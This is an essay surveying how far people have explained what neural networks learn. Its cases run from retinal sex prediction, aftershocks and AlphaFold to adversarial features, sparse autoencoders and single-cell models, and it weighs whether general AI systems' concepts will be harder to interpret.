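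The people in Delavari and colleagues' study matched a weak network, which was trained on only 3,306 photographs and scored 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. The researchers take the match as consistent with people having learned everything the researchers extracted from the network. But the network that made the problem famous scored 0.97, and nobody has taught people to come close to that. The study also had no group that practised without hearing the explanation, so some of the gain could come from unnamed cues that people picked up during practice.

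Dieck and colleagues had less success. Their online quiz had a tutorial on vessel angles, 50 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, although the best scored around 70%. The quiz showed one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. By the usual conversion, Delavari's 65.9% on pairs corresponds to roughly 61% on single photographs, so Delavari's lesson still looks better, perhaps because it covered more features. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network must also use features that remain "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

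### What is still unexplained in 2026

Work since then has added more applications than explanations. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to predict sex from photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. The photographs were matched for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar, and the networks reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. In healthy eyes the heat maps had looked alike for both sexes, but in diseased eyes they highlighted the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suspect that the disease may take a different course in each sex, but they write that the specific features remain unclear. The method therefore still produced locations and a hypothesis seven years after Poplin's paper came out in a journal.

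Yamashita's group later used a regression on 42 properties of 1,653 healthy eyes to predict sex, with an AUC of 0.804. The eyes belonged to people over 40 on the Japanese island of Kumejima. In the group's work on children, the score rose from 56.3% at an average age of 8.5 to 73.1% at 11.5, which suggests that sex hormones play some part.

In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (March 2026), the group used the regression's output to rate retinas on a scale from masculine to feminine. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more feminine retinas than women without these conditions. But when the researchers put sex, age and the illnesses into one model, only sex remained significant. Scientists can use a partial explanation as a measuring instrument, but this one has produced few findings so far.

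How much of the network's ability do the named features cover? One way to answer is to express the regression's advantage over guessing as a share of the network's:

(0.804 − 0.5)/(0.97 − 0.5) ≈ 0.65.

On this measure, named properties account for about two thirds of the advantage, and the trained ophthalmologists, with an AUC of 0.659, achieved about one third. The two-thirds figure is rough because the two AUCs behind it come from different populations, and Betzler's group found that networks do worse on older people. A regression with both Yamashita's 42 properties and Delavari's 14 hypotheses might do better, because Yamashita's set doesn't include the number of vessel branches and Delavari's doesn't include the vessel angles.

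The figure also doesn't measure how much of the network's own computation anyone understands, because the regression might get two thirds of the way using cues that the network ignores. To find out, researchers would have to change only the vessel angles or the ring in a photograph and see whether the network's answer changes. Dieck's grey squares do this for whole regions, but they remove every feature in a region at once.

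### Aftershocks and the model with two parameters

A large earthquake changes the stress in the surrounding rock, and smaller earthquakes, called aftershocks, follow in some places but not others. Seismologists had long tried to predict where using the Coulomb failure stress change, an estimate of whether nearby rock has moved closer to slipping. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained a neural network on more than 131,000 pairs of main shocks and aftershocks. The network took in the calculated stress changes at each point on a grid around the rupture and estimated the probability of an aftershock there. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the Coulomb quantity.

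The same researchers then looked at what the network had learned and found that it closely matched measures of stress already in textbooks. Three of these measures each accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. One was the largest change in shear stress, and another was the von Mises criterion, which engineers use to estimate when metal will start to deform permanently.

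Mignan and Broccardo (2019) went further in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. The network had 13,451 adjustable numbers. They replaced it with a logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single artificial neuron and in its simplest form computes

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *bx*)),

where *x* is a measured quantity and *a* and *b* are the adjustable numbers. Their model had two such numbers in total, and its AUC was also about 0.85.

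The network had still been useful, because it showed that seismologists had been relying on a poor measure. But a deep network was unnecessary, and once people had the right quantity, the network had no remaining advantage for Schwartz's argument to apply to. This success is therefore weak evidence about superhuman concepts. The explanation came quickly because the pattern was simple, and a superhuman system's advantage might come from more complicated patterns. Counts of unexplained networks can also mislead, since a network can look mysterious only because nobody has tried a simple model yet. In the retina case, people have tried simple models, and the network still outperforms them.

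### Race in X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUCs on X-rays ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, and the networks also worked on CT scans and mammograms. Doctors cannot identify a patient's race from these images.

The researchers tested obvious shortcuts the networks might have used to predict race. If the networks were relying on differences in body weight, body mass index alone should have predicted race well, but its AUC was only 0.55. The distribution of diseases gave 0.61. The networks could still predict race when the researchers cropped the images, added noise or filtered out much of the detail, so no single region or level of detail seemed to explain the predictions.

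Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects what networks predict about race. Some of the race signal therefore seems to be an artefact of how the images were made. Correcting for these settings also reduced a bias in which networks missed disease more often in some groups of patients.

This does not account for the whole signal. The rest may be hard to name because self-reported race is a social category that only loosely follows ancestry, so there may be no single anatomical difference behind it. That problem doesn't arise when predicting sex from the retina. A network could combine hundreds of weak statistical differences, each easy to describe, into a strong prediction, and a complete explanation would then be a very long list. A general system may have concepts of this kind too.

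### An orbit model without Newton

For planetary orbits, unlike in the retina and X-ray cases, scientists already knew what the network should have found. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict a planet's next position. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to predict the force acting on the planet. This should have been easy if the network had been using Newton's law of gravitation to predict the orbits. But the formula that best fitted its force predictions was not Newton's, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas.

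In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) call this the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that researchers who interpret a model are studying the model rather than the world, and that the obstacle is often that the model never learned the underlying mechanism. They therefore want developers to build mechanisms into the training of scientific models instead of looking for them afterwards.

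Some failures to find a law inside a network may have been misread as evidence of an alien concept. The network may have only a patchwork of local rules that work on the data it has seen, with no deep concept for people to understand. A patchwork should break down in unfamiliar conditions, so a superhuman system whose skill holds up in those conditions is less likely to be one.

Posner and colleagues generalise from a handful of cases, though, and one network trained on orbits doesn't show that larger systems with broader training would also miss Newton's law. The test also depended on knowing that law beforehand, so it can't be used to check whether a network has learned a law that physicists haven't discovered.

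### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's structure from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists use its predictions widely, and they know in broad terms what the system relies on. It compares a protein with related proteins from other species, and its accuracy depends heavily on that comparison. But biologists don't seem to have gained a better intuition for how proteins fold.

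Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, contrast AlphaFold, whose discoveries have not yet become new human intuitions, with game-playing programs, whose strategies people have adopted. In July 2026, Posner and colleagues still described protein-folding models as predictors and not explainers. Both groups make the point in passing, and neither tested it. Researchers could test it the way the retina study did, by asking structural biologists to predict protein shapes, teaching them whatever regularities anyone has extracted from AlphaFold, and asking them to predict again. Until someone does, the claim that AlphaFold has produced little new intuition is an impression that informed people share, and small gains in particular laboratories could easily have gone unnoticed.

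Brinkmann and colleagues ran an experiment on when machine discoveries spread among people. The 1,155 participants moved through networks of linked points, collecting rewards, and the best strategy was to accept losses early to reach much larger rewards later. In 15 populations made up only of humans, one participant out of 600 discovered this strategy. In another 15 populations, three machine players that had learned the strategy took part in the first generation only, and later generations could choose whom to copy. In nine of these populations people were still using the strategy in the last generation, and in each generation about 30% to 50% of the participants could describe it in writing.

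That strategy fits into one sentence ("take the early losses"), and people could see that it earned more. What AlphaFold has learned about folding may not be so easy to summarize. Brinkmann and colleagues place it among discoveries that people cannot learn or preserve, but this goes beyond their evidence, since nobody has shown that no teachable rule exists. Biologists are also under less pressure to look for one, because they can get a protein's shape from the program in minutes, whereas chess players have to play tournaments without an engine.

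### Sorting the outcomes

These cases ended in five kinds of outcome, and one case can involve more than one of them.

- **Named with existing words.** Researchers match something the network may be using to a property people already had a term for, as with the darkness around the optic disc. Researchers have done the same for some features inside protein models.
- **Reduced to something simpler.** A small model does as well as the network, as with aftershocks.
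- **Traced to an artefact.** The signal comes from how people collected the data. The X-ray case belongs here in part.
- **Partly explained.** Some of the network's advantage has a description and some doesn't, as with the retina.
- **Unexplained.** Nobody has a description that people can use, as with AlphaFold and with whatever the orbit network relies on in place of Newton's law.

The table counts time from the first publication of each result.

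| Predictor | Outcome | Time the explanation took | Level of legibility reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from retinal photographs | Partly explained, with several differences named in existing words | About 3 years to the first named differences and 6 to a successful lesson; incomplete after more than 8 | People can describe some differences and use them to get about 66% of pairs right; nobody has tested whether they can predict the network's answers |
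| Aftershock locations | Reduced to something simpler | None for the matching stress measures, which were in the original paper; about 1 year for the two-parameter model | People can predict the network's answers, describe the pattern and use it |
| Self-reported race from X-rays | Partly traced to an artefact, otherwise unexplained | About 2 years for the part due to imaging settings; the rest is open | People can describe part of the signal; no evidence that they can use it |
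| Planetary orbits | Expected law absent; what the network uses is unexplained | The original study showed the absence; the rest is open | None |
| Protein shapes (AlphaFold) | Unexplained in a form people can use | Open after more than 5 years | None that anyone has measured, although people use the predictions |

This table doesn't give a reliable success rate, because of how the cases got into it. Unpublished failures make the list look too optimistic. Fame has the opposite effect, because people retell the retina and X-ray results for being baffling, while a network whose features turned out to be obvious never becomes an example in an argument about alien concepts. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so nobody can say whether the list is too optimistic or too pessimistic. The rate also depends on what counts as a success. Three of the five cases (60%) succeeded if naming at least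 one real cue is enough, but only the aftershock case (20%) did if the explanation has to cover the network's whole advantage. With five cases, adding or dropping one would change either figure considerably. A less biased estimate would need a list of predictors drawn up before anyone knew which ones could be explained, with abandoned attempts included.

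## Whether a narrow target makes features easier to explain

Before scientists tried to explain the five networks in the table, they knew what each one had to predict. A general system has no single target, which could make its concepts harder or easier to understand. There are reasonable arguments for both.

### The argument that a label helps

The argument that a narrow target makes explanation easier has four premises:

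1. A narrow predictor has one known label, so researchers know what its features are for.
2. Knowing this rules out most candidate explanations.
3. Researchers can test a proposed explanation by using it to predict the label.
4. A general system has no such label.

If all four are true, the features of a general system should be harder to explain.

The first two premises fit the retina work. Because the label was sex, researchers could consider hormones, chromosomes and mascara, and ignore anything that doesn't differ between men and women. Someone who finds an unfamiliar feature in a language model can't narrow the possibilities this way. The feature might help with grammar, recalling a fact, judging the user's mood, or several of these at once.

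Some evidence also suggests that narrow training makes a model easier to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 language models that had received extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. The researchers ran each model and its original version on the opening words of unrelated web pages and averaged the difference in internal activity. When they added this difference to a model's activity while it was writing, the subject of its extra training came up even if the prompt asked for a joke about a barista. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the extra training removed most of the trace.

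The researchers warn that narrowly trained models may therefore be unrealistic stand-ins for broadly trained ones. This supports the first premise only weakly, because the agent recovered the subject of the training, which was already known for the retina network. The researchers also suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, so a well-trained scientific predictor might not have them.

The third premise is the strongest. Mignan and Broccardo could show that their simple model matched the aftershock network because they could score both on where aftershocks had occurred. Similarly, estimating that named properties cover about two thirds of the retina network's advantage required knowing each patient's sex. But predicting the label, as with the regression on vessel angles, tests an explanation of the retina, not of the network. Testing an explanation of the network requires experiments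 on the network itself, and researchers can run such experiments on general systems too.

The fourth premise is mostly right about current practice. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers who evaluate sparse autoencoders on image models largely rely on proxy measures or on looking at examples. They instead match each feature to concepts that people have annotated, then check the match with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. This method supplies the missing labels only for concepts people already have, so it can't confirm a superhuman concept.

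Someone who doubts the fourth premise could reply that researchers can create a label whenever they need one. For example, they could ask a general system to sort retinal photographs by sex, check its answers, and study only the features it uses for that task. The system would then be about as easy to study on that task as a narrow predictor. This works for questions with known answers, but it doesn't help much when a system proposes a research strategy and nobody knows whether the strategy is good, which is where superhuman concepts would matter most.

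### The argument that a label hurts

A network trained to predict one label benefits from any property that correlates with that label, however strange, and its training doesn't favor properties that would be useful elsewhere. A general system has to use the same features for many tasks, so a correlation that helps with only one task is less useful. People also reuse their concepts across tasks, so reused features may be more likely to resemble human concepts.

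The best-known evidence for the first half of this argument comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. They argued that the changes exploit patterns that people can't see but that do predict the right answer. Many researchers had previously treated these errors as glitches.

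They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[*y·f(x)*] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an opponent makes the worst possible small change *δ* to every image:

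E[min over *δ* of *y·f(x + δ)*] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0.

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features. For example, it doesn't favor ears and a tail over any other pattern that predicts "dog" equally well.

To test whether networks learn non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each photograph imperceptibly so that a trained network would put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. A new network trained on this collection got 63.3% right on unaltered photographs with correct labels, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original collection and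 10% for guessing.

In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned what dogs look like from these pictures would call normal dogs cats and fail the test. The network still got 43.7% right, so it must have relied heavily on the invisible patterns. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the scores were 87.9% for the easier version and 64.4% for the harder one. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

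The invisible patterns may be a problem mainly for networks that train on labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that contained only non-robust features. They used ordinary training on labels and three self-supervised methods, in which the network learns from the images alone, for example by filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then measured how well images could be classified from each network's internal activity, as a share of what the same method achieved with normal images. On the Tiny-ImageNet collection, the share was 65% for training on labels and 14% for a method based on removing noise. With features that people could see, the shares were 88% and 86%. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts that are useful within one way of training and nearly useless outside it.

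This favors general systems, since much of their training uses no labels. But the non-robust images came from a network trained on labels, so the results show only that its shortcuts don't transfer to self-supervised networks. Those networks might have invisible shortcuts of their own. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one training method hardly worked on networks trained by another, as one would expect if each method led to its own shortcuts.

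### How alien the invisible patterns are

Later work has complicated the 2019 result. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the wrong-label experiments and agree that the invisible patterns exist, but they found that some adversarial examples don't use them. To tell which ones, they trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and gave them the images that fooled the original. If an image also changed the copies' answers, it exploited a pattern in the data; otherwise it exploited a quirk of one network, which they call a bug. When the changes to the images were very small, a sizeable share of the successful attacks exploited bugs. Larger changes mostly exploited patterns in the data.

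Researchers could usefully run the same check on narrow scientific predictors. Before anyone spends years on a puzzling feature, they could train several copies of the network and see whether all of them respond to it. A feature that only one copy has is unlikely to be a discovery about the world.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation. Superposition is the crowding of properties within a layer, which sparse autoencoders are meant to undo. Properties that share space interfere with one another, so an attacker can change many unrelated ones slightly, and the interference adds up until the answer changes. If so, the attacker's change looks like noise to people because it mixes many features, each of which might make sense alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that training on the wrong labels works because these mixtures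 contain useful features.

Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to represent 100 features with only 20 numbers, so that the features overlap, which is called superposition. Networks with more superposition were easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced it. In a real image network they couldn't control superposition directly, but sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of attack-resistant versions more accurately, as you would expect if those versions had less superposition. If Gorton and Lewis are right, the invisible patterns that networks respond to are weaker evidence for concepts people could never understand, because better tools might separate the overlapping features. Their account may also mean that general systems are harder to explain, since they have to represent far more properties than a retina network does. But general systems are also larger, so it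 isn't clear that they would have more superposition.

Two other works suggest that people could understand some of these patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with visible ones and may be more interpretable than they appear. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them. Being able to predict the labels is one form of understanding, even if nobody could describe what the network was using.

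### Varied data and a single goal

The second half of the argument, that breadth produces cleaner features, has less support. The most suggestive evidence comes from networks trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. For *Understanding RL Vision*, researchers varied the number of randomly generated levels used in training. Two researchers then rated whether the networks' features made sense, for example whether a feature consistently responded to the same kind of object. Averaged over both raters and two networks, about 20% of features made sense after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. Training on more levels also raised the share of new levels the networks completed from 63% to about 99%.

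The researchers proposed a "diversity hypothesis", that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are varied enough. With little variety, a network can memorize instead of learning what a buzzsaw looks like in general. They call the hypothesis highly unproven. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating when the trend seemed clear. Adding more visual variety to the game did not improve one of their methods, which generates an image that strongly activates a feature.

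The CoinRun network had a single goal, collecting the coin, and most of its features still made sense once the levels varied enough. In this experiment, interpretability depended on the variety of the data, so the result doesn't show that a narrow target makes features harder to explain. A scientific predictor with one label can be trained on very varied data or on photographs from a single clinic, and the diversity hypothesis predicts more interpretable features in the first case.

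Broad training may not produce clean features either. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) challenges the belief that internal representations improve as models grow. It hypothesizes that training towards a specific objective tends to break one piece of information into redundant fragments and tangle them with fragments of others. Predicting a narrow label is a specific objective, and so is predicting the next word, which is how developers begin training a language model. If the hypothesis is right, both kinds of system could have messy features.

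### People's understanding of six vision models

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) directly compared how well people understood models with narrower and broader training. They used six vision transformers, a common type of network for processing images. Two were supervised models of different sizes, trained on labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models, trained broadly so that people can adapt them to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

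For each of the six models, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity near the end of the network. They then chose 559 photographs of a wide range of objects and took the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of each photograph, which came to about 6,000 features in total. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated it, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it as much as possible.

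The participants then took one of two tests:

- **Localizability.** The participant sees a new photograph and clicks where the feature should be active. A heat map of the new photograph determines the score. On the scale, 0 is the least active spot, 50 is average activity and 100 is the most active spot.
- **Semanticity.** The participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence in it. Another AI model measures how well the description fits the photographs, and the researchers also measure how similar different people's descriptions are.

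Researchers had previously used a test in which people picked which of two images activated a feature. Colin and colleagues found that people could often pass it by elimination. When they replaced the informative example images with nearly uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting for this reversed the earlier ranking of the two models.

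Of about 440 participants, 377 passed the quality checks, giving about 13,400 usable responses. The table shows each model's median localizability, its score when the same clicks are compared with a different kind of heat map, and the agreement between descriptions (higher means more similar).

| Model | Training | Localizability | With the second heat map | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger supervised | Labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 |
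| Smaller supervised | Labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 |

The larger supervised model is the fair comparison for the four foundation models because it is the same size. It beat all four on localizability, agreement and how well descriptions fitted the photographs. People could also be confident but wrong, as with DINOv2, which got the highest confidence ratings but came last on localizability and agreement.

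With the second kind of heat map, the larger supervised model's lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised model falls behind both CLIP and DINOv3. Colin and colleagues are right that the broad ordering survives, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on how one scores the clicks.

They also tested whether more capable models were less interpretable, and found no significant correlation between any interpretability score and performance at classifying images, dividing an image into objects and surfaces, or working out which parts of an image belong to the same object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six models are too few to support that conclusion, because a correlation across six models has to be stronger than about 0.81 to count as significant. For the first two tasks, all the correlations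 were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. More capable models could well be somewhat harder to understand, and the study was probably too small to detect it.

Two properties did predict interpretability. The first was locality, which measures how much a feature's activity is concentrated in one part of the image. It correlated with localizability at 0.91 and with the two measures of description at 0.99 and 0.82. People can more easily identify a feature that responds to a turtle's shell than one that responds to half the scene. The second was coarse alignment, meaning that the model groups things into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. Its correlations with interpretability were about 0.85 on one dataset of human judgments, but weaker and not significant on another. Agreement with people about fine differences, such as those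 between two butterfly species, didn't predict interpretability.

The locality result suggests that developers can make a foundation model's features more local by changing how they train it. DINOv3's training objective encourages local features, and the model scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. So the foundation models' lower scores may come partly from particular training choices rather than from breadth itself.

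Colin and colleagues raise the possibility that foundation models perform well partly because they develop "superhuman" features that people can't easily understand. Their experiment doesn't test this, because a diffuse feature that blends an object with its background would also get a low score, even if it weren't superhuman.

The study is the closest thing to a direct test of the narrow-target argument, but it is still some way from the question about superhuman concepts:

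- It covers only vision. Nobody can click on the location of a feature that represents a legal argument or a step in a proof.
- None of the six models is superhuman in general, although some exceed human performance on particular benchmarks.
- The supervised models had 1,000 classes to learn, while the retina network had one label with two values. A thousand varied classes may give a model more reason to learn reusable features than one label does, so an even narrower target might make features worse.
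- The classes were everyday categories such as "mud turtle", so features that help to recognize them are likely to match things people can already name. "Male" is an everyday word too, but it doesn't correspond to anything ophthalmologists could see in a retina.
- The researchers chose features by their importance for classifying ImageNet photographs. The supervised models had trained for this kind of task, and the foundation models had not, which may have favored the supervised ones.

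### Which way the difference points

The lack of a single target probably makes general systems harder to explain, so the forecast should be more pessimistic. The main reason is that researchers can check their explanations against a label, whether or not narrow training produces cleaner features. The comparison of the six vision models supports the same conclusion, though its margin is small under one scoring method.

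The evidence on the features themselves is close to balanced. Non-robust features show that training on labels can produce patterns people can't see, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that those patterns matter less in other kinds of training. If general systems do have cleaner features, that could outweigh the loss of the label, especially for tasks where researchers can supply their own label.

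I think the overall effect is about 65% likely to be negative, and the shift should be small. A better test would be to train networks of the same design on the same retinal photographs, some to predict only sex and others without labels, and then give ophthalmologists both of Colin and colleagues' tests. If they understood the features of the label-free networks better, the shift should probably change sign.

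## What existing vocabularies contribute

Most successful explanations of narrow predictors have relied on something people had already named, as the explanation of the dark ring relied on the optic disc. The chance of explaining a predictor therefore depends partly on how many names its field has. It may also depend on whether the model has learned those names. A retina network trains only on photographs, while a language model trains on much of what people have written.

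### Matches, combinations and concepts with no anchor

A machine concept can match a human concept, combine human concepts in a way nobody has used before, or have no anchor at all.

The aftershock network is an example of a match, because what it had learned closely tracked stress measures that were already in textbooks.

The scale from feminine to masculine retinas that Yamashita's group built is an example of a new combination of familiar concepts. It is a weighted sum of 42 named measurements, and nobody had a word for that sum. People can understand every measurement in such a concept and still be unable to use it, because nobody can add up 42 measurements by eye. Combinations are also hard to find. A vocabulary of 33,000 concepts yields about 544 million pairs and 6 trillion triples, so learning that a machine concept combines familiar ones doesn't narrow the search much.

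It is less clear that any machine concept has no anchor in existing vocabularies. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) discusses a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, AlphaGo surprised the experts with its 37th move and went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move came from a general concept that nobody has understood yet. But AlphaGo also searches ahead from the position on the board, so the move may have come from calculations about that one position.

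To show that a machine concept has no anchor, researchers would need to establish four things:

- The network uses the concept, so altering it changes the output.
- Other networks trained separately on the same data develop it too.
- It isn't a mixture of simpler features that a better tool could separate.
- People fail to learn it even after a serious attempt to teach them.

No recorded case meets all four tests. The apparent failure to learn in Dieck and colleagues' quiz may simply reflect a bad lesson, since Delavari and colleagues' later lesson worked better. Hardly anyone has run all four tests on the same concept, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that unanchored concepts don't exist.

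### Protein features and a database of names

Sparse autoencoders have worked well on protein models, where the vocabulary is unusually good. ESM-2, a protein language model, learned to fill in missing amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) much as other language models learn to fill in missing words. Biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of proteins do, and the Swiss-Prot database stores these records in a standard form, for example by marking the positions where a protein binds a metal.

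The researchers behind *InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2's internal activity and compared the resulting features with Swiss-Prot's concepts. They scored each match with the F1 score, which combines two questions. How many of the positions where the feature is active does Swiss-Prot mark with the concept (precision, *P*)? How many of the positions that Swiss-Prot marks does the feature pick out (recall, *R*)? The score is

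F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Suppose a feature is active at 100 positions, Swiss-Prot marks 80 of these as binding sites, and it marks 160 binding sites in total. Then the precision *P* is 0.8, the recall *R* is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. The autoencoder's features matched Swiss-Prot's concepts better than the individual numbers in ESM-2's layers did. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), the work found thousands of features that correspond to binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains. Other groups have since used such features to steer the protein sequences that models generate, which suggests that the models use these features.

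A feature can score badly against Swiss-Prot for several reasons. It may be narrower than the Swiss-Prot category. For example, a feature that responds only to zinc-binding sites will have perfect precision but low recall if Swiss-Prot lists all metal-binding sites together. Swiss-Prot may also be incomplete, so that a feature which correctly finds an unrecorded binding site seems to be making mistakes. Or Swiss-Prot may have no such category, either because the feature is noise or because biologists haven't thought of the concept. We can't tell which of these is the case from the score alone.

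InterPLM's website therefore also shows information about features that doesn't depend on Swiss-Prot. Users can see where a feature is active along the chain of amino acids and in the folded protein, which proteins activate it, and which other features resemble it. Some features respond to amino acids that are close together in the folded protein but may be far apart in the chain. A biologist could recognize that pattern without a database entry, but someone has to look at the feature, and the number of features is growing quickly. The autoencoder for ESMC, a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters, has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active at each amino acid. The activity of these features on 6.8 billion proteins is public.

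Matching features to annotations, like probing, can only find concepts that people have already named. A high share of matches shows that the model has rediscovered a lot of biology, but the remaining features may be harder to understand, because people probably named the concepts that were easiest to name first.

### Gene activity and the wrong kind of match

The models Geneformer and scGPT learned from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells (about 33 million cells for scGPT). Biologists also have a large vocabulary for gene functions and pathways. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that between 29% and 59% of the features in these models matched known biology. The features also formed 141 groups whose members tended to be active together. A standard method for finding the main directions of variation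 would have missed 99.8% of the features.

The researchers then asked whether the models represent how genes control one another. Two genes can be co-expressed, meaning active in the same cells, because one switches the other on or because a third gene switches on both. Biologists can tell the difference by perturbing a gene, for example switching it off, and watching what else changes. The features had a specificity of only 6.2% when tested against perturbations, and a control with several tissues suggested that the low specificity was due to the models. The researchers concluded that the models represent co-expression and pathways but very little causal regulation.

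*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another method. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on one gene when it processes another, so a strong weight might indicate that one gene regulates the other. The researchers used these weights to score links between genes, using data that included experiments in which biologists had switched genes off. The weights mostly reflected co-expression rather than regulation. Posner and colleagues also cite a study in which single-cell foundation models predicted the effects of perturbing a gene no better than simpler methods did.

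This problem arose because the features' labels implied more than the models had learned, not because researchers lacked words. If researchers name a feature after a pathway, readers may assume that the model represents how the pathway works, when it may only represent which genes tend to be active together. A count of labelled features can therefore overstate how much people understand. The better test is whether a label helps someone predict what the model will do when conditions change.

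Protein models and gene-activity models both have rich vocabularies, so the difference between them must come from somewhere else. Evolution may have served as something like the missing experiments for proteins, because mutations that break a binding site tend to disappear. Protein sequences therefore carry information about which parts matter. Snapshots of gene activity carry less information about what would happen if a gene stopped working. If this is right, the quality of the training data limits how much names can help.

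### Risk markers that nobody listed in advance

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for medical concepts without starting from a predefined list. It used abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. For each kind of data, a large pretrained model turned a patient's records into numbers, and a sparse autoencoder split those numbers into features. The autoencoders, trained on 14,652 patients at one site, found 3,315 features in the reports, 627 in the laboratory results and 343 in the scans, or 4,285 in total.

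Holland and colleagues checked each feature against 141 diseases that patients developed one to four years after the scan, which made 604,185 comparisons. To limit chance findings, they accepted only associations with a p-value below 8.28 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. That left 4,463 associations involving 397 features. When they tested these associations on 26,976 patients in three other groups, 69.3% replicated in the first group and 74.3% in the second. In the third, where few patients had laboratory results, 54.7% of the associations from scans and reports replicated.

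Many of the 397 concepts match something doctors know. One feature in the reports corresponds to cirrhosis of the liver with varices (swollen veins). Each standard deviation increase in a patient's score on this feature was associated with 1.64 to 2.55 times the odds of later liver cancer, depending on the group. Liver cancer is a known complication of cirrhosis, so the result reproduces an established fact.

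The scans are more interesting for the question about unnamed concepts, because radiologists' reports did not consistently mention nearly half of the high-risk concepts found in the scans. Radiologists may be unable to see these patterns, but they also leave out things they can see that are irrelevant to the reason for the scan. Medicine may therefore already have terms for some concepts missing from the reports. Researchers could test whether radiologists can see each concept by showing them scans that score high and low on it and asking them to tell which is which.

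The 397 concepts are about 9% of the 4,285 features, but that share doesn't measure how many features people can understand. Holland and colleagues dropped the others because they had no strong link to later disease.

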